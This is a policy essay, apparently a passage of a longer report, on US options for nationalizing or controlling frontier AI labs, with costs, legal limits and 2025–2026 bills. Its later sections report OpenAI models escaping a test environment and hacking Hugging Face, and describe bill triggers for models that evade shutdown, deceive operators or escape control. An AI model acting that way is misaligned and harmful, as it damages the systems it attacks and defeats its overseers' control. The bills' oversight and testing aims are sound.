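When the government takes over tracks, plutonium plants or mortgages, it keeps them, but the researchers at an AI lab can resign. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that a seizure would probably be self-defeating for this reason. Much of a lab's most valuable knowledge, jhallard says, is in people's heads and has never been fully written down, such as which experiments to trust or why a training run went wrong. A handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one. Many of them are already rich, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so they can easily move to a rival.

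In jhallard's scenario, the government first forces a lab to retrain a model. People stop working late. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and reorganizing their teams slows everyone else down. Investors begin to worry about political risk, so the lab struggles to raise money for computing it has already ordered. The government guarantees the lab's debts and takes board seats in return. Security clearances then divide the staff, customers leave for better products, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

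The scenario is invented, with each loss leading to another, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. Many scientists left Los Alamos soon after World War II and the laboratory struggled, but it recovered and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. However, it had years to recover, and an AI lab might have only months.

jhallard also gives a reason to expect the problem to shrink, which is that the labs are automating their own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. One that depends on 15 executives and a largely automated research process would be more like an ordinary defense contractor. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading labs' code, so the staff may already have lost some of their leverage.

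A statute could make staying more attractive to employees. The 1946 act let the commission set pay outside civil-service rules, and an AI act would need the same exemption, because top researchers earn many times a federal salary. But employees also own shares, so paying the owners fairly would make many employees rich enough to leave. The government could pay in installments for the shares they had not yet earned, on condition that they stayed. It could not order them to stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor.

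Congress could also ban large private training runs, so that a researcher who resigned could not do the same work at another American company. The 1946 act made it a crime to take part in producing fissionable material abroad, but a similar rule for AI would be hard to enforce against a Canadian or French researcher who went home. Banning private training runs would also turn the takeover of one lab into a ban on most of an industry, and some researchers might retire anyway.

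### An outline act for one lab

If Congress wanted temporary control of a lab because it considered the lab's newest model too dangerous for private hands, the act could look like this.

| Part | Provision | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The president certifies that the model has failed a defined safety test and that the lab cannot secure it; both chambers approve within 60 days | Conrail, with a stricter vote |
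| Assets | The government gets a copy of the weights, code and training data, and the use of the lab's computing; the company keeps ownership | Railroads |
| Operator | The company runs the lab under contract to a five-member commission, which can stop any training run | Atomic energy |
| Payment | The government pays for each year of use, with 90 percent of its estimate up front; a court settles disputes | Railroads |
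| Staff | Pay is outside civil-service rules, with bonuses for staying; large training runs elsewhere require a license | Atomic energy, except the bonuses |
| Oversight | A joint committee of Congress has a right to full information, and outside inspectors test the models | Atomic energy, except the outside testers |
| End date | Control ends after two years unless Congress passes another act | None; the railroad deadline depended on a treaty |

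The trigger for a takeover would be the hardest part to write. In 1917, anyone could see that the trains were not running, but a safety test for AI requires agreement on what counts as dangerous, and the lab would know more about its model than the officials judging it. The Conrail voting rule would also have to change, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber of Congress cannot veto executive action.

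The lab's lawyers would probably object that Congress had singled out one company. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. But in 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that took custody of former President Richard Nixon's papers and tapes, because it found that the law was not meant to punish him. The government later paid his estate $18 million for them. An AI act would be safer from this challenge if it applied to any lab that met the trigger.

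### What the lab would cost

Suppose this lab had revenue of $40 billion in the past year. jhallard puts the price of frontier labs in early 2026 at about 25 times revenue, which would make this one worth $1 trillion, roughly a year's US defense budget. Anthropic's funding round in February 2026 implied a similar multiple, valuing the company at $380 billion when its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. Even at 15 times revenue, the imaginary lab would be worth $600 billion.

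The 1918 formula gives a very different answer. The table applies it to the lab and to an imaginary railroad, assuming that investors want a 6 percent annual return.

| | Railroad in 1917 | AI lab in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income, first year | $11 million | −$3 billion |
| Operating income, second year | $12 million | −$6 billion |
| Operating income, third year | $13 million | $1.5 billion |
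| Three-year average | $12 million | −$2.5 billion |
| Most the formula allows per year | $12 million | Nothing |
| Market value | $200 million | $1 trillion |
| 6 percent of market value | $12 million | $60 billion |

Market value is the price of owning a company permanently, while the formula sets a yearly rent, so the bottom row converts market value into a yearly sum. For the railroad, the two methods agree, because investors valued it at about what it was already earning. Investors value the lab for profits they expect years from now, and the lab is spending most of its revenue in pursuit of them. The formula averages past earnings, so it includes that spending but none of the profits it may bring. For the two years of control in the outline act, the owners would get nothing under the formula, but they could ask for $120 billion, plus damages if the lab had fallen behind by the time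 they got it back.

The 1918 act addressed a milder form of this problem by letting the president depart from the formula where it was "plainly inequitable", for example because recent investment had not yet shown up in earnings or because of "undeveloped or abnormal conditions". A fast-growing AI lab would qualify on both grounds. Congress could not save much money by copying the formula, because a company could always sue for just compensation.

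The government would have better arguments about the market value itself. It could argue that investors had been too optimistic, or that the price of a small block of shares in a funding round is a poor guide to the value of the whole company. It would probably gain less from a fall in the price after it threatened a seizure, because courts usually disregard changes in value caused by the government's own plan.

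### Control by steps

The cost is one reason to expect something less than a takeover. The AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in 2024 that the government is unlikely to consolidate AI development in a single national project and will instead gain control in steps, which they call soft nationalization. They expect officials to worry that full ownership would end the competition that keeps American AI ahead. They also point out that some labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion and would be hard to separate from the rest of the business.

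Their strongest argument is that the government could get most of what it wants for less. It could place inspectors in the labs, require security clearances for researchers, approve large training runs in advance or appoint directors. Cheng and Katzke expect the government to add such measures as new security concerns arise. They do not rule out a full takeover, but their example is a biotech startup whose AI makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses, and such a company would be far cheaper to buy than a frontier lab.

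Events since then mostly fit their prediction. The Pentagon has fought Anthropic over contract terms and bought shares in other companies, but it has not tried to take over a lab. The prediction is hard to disprove, however, because soft nationalization as they describe it includes everything from reporting rules to majority ownership.

Small steps can also make a sudden takeover easier. Wilson seized the railroads with a power that Congress had granted 16 months earlier, and the housing regulator used one that was less than two months old. A licensing system for AI could make a later takeover quicker, because it would give officials detailed knowledge of the labs and some legal authority over them. It could also make the takeover cheaper, because it would probably lower the labs' market value, and the government does not usually have to compensate owners for losses caused by regulation.

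## Bills on public ownership and control of AI companies, 2025 and 2026

Congress has not created or funded the AGI program that the Commission recommended in 2024, and no member appears to have introduced a bill to do so. Members have instead proposed bills that would let the government inspect AI companies, stop their models or, in one case, take half of their shares.

### What Congress did with the recommendation

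The closest Congress has come to enacting the "Manhattan Project" recommendation is a clause in the defense authorization act for 2026, which it passed in December 2025. The clause requires the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must track progress toward AGI, assess what rival countries are doing, and draft a strategy for adopting and overseeing such systems. Its report is due at the end of January 2027. The clause does not fund AGI development, authorize multiyear contracts or assign a DX rating.

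Some members of Congress who discussed AGI were more interested in restraining it than in having the government buy it. At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with China, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill to make AGI follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

The Genesis Mission is separate from the Commission's program, though the two are sometimes confused. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The mission aims to speed up science rather than build AGI, and an executive order cannot provide the new money and contracting powers that the Commission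 wanted from Congress.

### The testing bill and its nationalization clause

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to start a testing program for the most powerful AI systems. Testers would look for signs that a system might escape human control, deceive its operators or help an enemy build weapons, and some of the testing would be classified. The bill covers any system whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The department could propose a different definition, but only Congress could put it into effect.

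Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release a covered system without complying. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. For the imaginary lab in the previous section, with $40 billion in yearly revenue, the minimum would be less than 1 percent of a day's revenue. A rich company might pay it, so the deterrent would depend on how far above the minimum the courts would go.

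The word "nationalization" appears once, in a list of the program's duties. The department would have to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work alone for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that get around human control. The clause requires only a study and would not let the department seize a company, buy its shares or run its data centers. Congress would get a detailed plan for oversight within 360 days, with yearly updates, and would have to pass another act to carry out a takeover.

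The power to demand weights could matter more than the nationalization clause, because no current statute clearly gives the government that power. S. 2938 limits the demand to material "necessary to carry out the program", but sets no rules on how the department must guard the weights, when it must delete them or whether another agency may use them. If Congress later decided to take over a lab, the government might already have a copy of its model.

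### Sanders's plan for half of the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026, as S. 4825. A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned investment fund, such as Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. Sanders's bill would finance the fund with a tax that AI companies pay in their own shares.

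The tax applies to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI. Those receipts include sales of AI chips, data centers, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. Chipmakers and cloud companies would therefore owe the tax along with the labs. Sanders's estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion implies that the companies together are worth about $14 trillion.

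A company with 1,000 shares, for example, would have to issue 1,000 new ones to the Treasury, which would then hold half of the 2,000 total. If the company later sold 100 more shares to investors, it would have to issue another 100 to the fund.

| | Before the tax | After the tax | After the later sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private shareholders | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Public fund | 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
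| Stake of someone with 100 original shares | 10% | 5% | 4.5% |

The company receives nothing for the fund's shares, so the original owners should expect their shares to lose about half their value. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but it applies again at the later sale and whenever a company gives shares to its employees. AI labs issue a lot of shares to raise money and pay staff. The penalty for underpayment uses a rate of 60 percent instead of 50, which would raise the government's stake above half.

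A company with other lines of business would have to split off its AI business within 90 days of the act. The two could not share officers or directors, and the AI company could not belong to any entity in another line of business. Google would have to split off DeepMind, and on a literal reading Amazon could not keep its stake in Anthropic. The timetable looks unrealistic, because AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to in January 1982. The drafting is also loose, since one sentence postpones the tax until the separation is complete and another imposes it at the 90-day deadline even if the separation is incomplete.

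### Half of the shares and control of the company

Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would choose them, with Senate approval, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would also put directors on each company's board. Those directors could favor workers' welfare or public safety over profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

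With 1,000 of the 2,000 shares, the commissioners could block any proposal that needs a majority, but they could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. Many small shareholders never vote, however, and if the owners of 200 private shares did not vote, the fund would win 1,000 to 800. Half of the equity would therefore usually give the fund control of a company with scattered owners. If a company's founders held the other half, they and the fund could each block the other's proposals.

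Some companies separate voting power from ownership. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of Anthropic's filing to go public, a single share that the co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. If the example company had one such founders' share in addition to its 1,000 ordinary shares, the fund would receive 1,000 ordinary shares and a second founders' share, because Sanders's bill requires payment in proportion to each class of share. The fund's voting power would then depend on the rights attached to the second founders' share.

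| Treatment of the second founders' share | Fund's votes | Founders' votes | Other shareholders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It splits the special votes equally with the first | 50% | About 25% | About 25% |
| It has no special votes, because they belong only to the founders | About 25% | 50.1% | About 25% |

The equal split is more consistent with the bill, which presumably matches each class of stock in order to match its votes. The bill also overrides any limit in a company's charter on how many shares it may issue. But it has no rule for votes that depend on who holds the share, and founders would have a strong incentive to write their charters that way. Anthropic is further protected by a trust that elects most of its board. If the trust's power came from the charter and not from a class of stock, the tax would not affect it, and the fund could hold half of Anthropic without choosing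 most of its directors.

Another limit on control in the bill seems to work against Sanders's aim of letting the public slow AI down. The commissioners may not vote their shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates how those companies compete. If they voted for the same pause in training at OpenAI and Anthropic, either company's other shareholders could argue that they had broken this rule. A vote to slow only one lab would be easier to defend in court but would do less to slow AI.

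### A tax or a taking

Congress has wide power to tax, and courts very rarely treat a tax as a taking that requires compensation. In 1916 the Supreme Court left room for an exception where a supposed tax is really confiscation. Shareholders would argue that this tax qualifies because it takes half of a company at once and gives the government voting power as well as a financial stake. They could also cite a 2015 Supreme Court decision that the government owed raisin growers compensation for a share of their crop. The government could answer that the raisin program was not a tax, and that nobody would lose an existing share because companies would issue new ones.

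The owners could also argue, perhaps more persuasively, that the levy is a "direct" tax. The Constitution requires direct taxes, other than income taxes, to be divided among the states in proportion to their populations, which would be unworkable here. Sanders's bill describes the levy as an excise, a tax on an activity. But the amount depends on how much equity exists, not on how much AI work the company does, so it looks a lot like a tax on property. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on shareholders in foreign companies and deliberately left open whether Congress may tax people simply for owning property.

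The bill would probably lose in court on one of these grounds, though no court has considered a tax quite like it. If a court ruled that the tax was a taking, the government would owe about $7 trillion by Sanders's figures, roughly what it spends in a year.

### The promised payments and the reaction

Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says the fund could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which would be enough. But the bill only authorizes that spending, and Congress would have to appropriate it. The bill also bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from company dividends, which fast-growing technology companies tend to keep small. If dividends came to 0.5 percent of the fund's value, each person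 would get about $100 a year. The office adds that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The government would not have paid for its shares, but they would still fall in value and the payments would shrink.

Two weeks earlier, on June 5, President Trump had raised a version of public ownership that was friendlier to the companies. According to Columbia Gorge News, he described federal shareholdings in AI companies as a possible "partnership with the American public" and said officials would consider the idea. Sanders dismissed what Trump and the companies had in mind as "5% of our profits back into the government". OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public wealth funds, and the bill's findings cite them as supporters of the idea, but supporting a fund does not mean supporting giving it half of the votes. *Tell Congress*, a petition from the progressive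 campaign group MoveOn, backs the full 50 percent.

Adam Thierer opposes government ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published ten days before the bill. He argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership, always for the same reasons. That pattern is a fair reason for caution, but such a call can still be right in a particular case, and Congress accepted one for nuclear material in 1946.

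Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the plan would give the government a reason to make sure AI companies never fail. The bill bars the fund from rescuing them, but Congress could still do so with other money, and voters who received a yearly payment from AI shares might want it to. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025 because other labs would replace one that failed, an argument that would be harder to make if the government owned half of each lab.

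### Control without ownership

Two events in the summer of 2026 drew attention to emergency powers. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline because it considered their safeguards too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

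Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, drew on both when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Large developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to use it. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue and, in general, models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing. The triggers include attempts by a model to evade shutdown, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

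Lieu thinks the June episode proves that the government lacks the power it needs, because officials had to improvise with a trade law that offered no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a shutdown "felt around the world". He has a point about the missing intermediate options. But the episode also shows that a president can take a leading lab's best models off the market without a new law, at least until a court intervenes.

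The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), relies more on routine inspection. The Commerce Department would license private organizations to assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

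The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The power to suspend internal use matters because OpenAI's models were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face. An order would also cover later versions made by modifying the model's weights. It would bind the developer and its affiliates, so a company could not avoid it by moving the model to a subsidiary. Neither an order nor a kill switch could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

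These stop orders would give the government much of the blocking power that Sanders seeks through shares, without having to buy or tax anything. They would not give the government a share of the profits or let it choose what a company builds.

### The superintelligence ban

Sanders also wants to ban artificial superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported new legislation on September 3, but his office's press release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the bill "forthcoming". He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, released the bill on September 23. It still had no number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), so Sanders had only announced the bill on September 3, not filed it.

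The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill could be worse for a lab's owners than losing half of their shares.

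The definition in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is very broad and includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition in S. 2938 also requires long-term autonomy and the potential to escape control. The ban would outlaw the AGI that the Commission wanted Congress to buy in 2024, and a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale in 2026 meet the definition too. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but much would depend on how the new department interpreted the definition.

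Some employees of AI companies endorsed the ban. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and supports the kill switch bill, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach." Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Trump, by contrast, said at the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

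### Where the bills stand

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | What the government would get | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Tests, weights on request and a study of options | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| S. 4825 | Half of the shares and votes | Introduced in the Senate, June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Power to order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
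| FRONTIER Act | Licensed inspectors and emergency stop orders | Text dated July 22, 2026 |
| Superintelligence ban | A ban, a pause and a new department | Text released September 23, 2026 |

S. 2938 had cosponsors from only two states by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, and Sanders's fund bill had none when he introduced it. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the kill switch bill before the end of the year. By late September, though, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

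This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but each starts over with a new number. Democrats will then be back in control of Congress. They argue that AI's rapid growth demands action, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), but in June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between those who preferred compromise and those who wanted sweeping rules. Trump can veto whatever they pass, and his talk of a "partnership" is too vague to show what kind of public stake, if any, he would sign into law.
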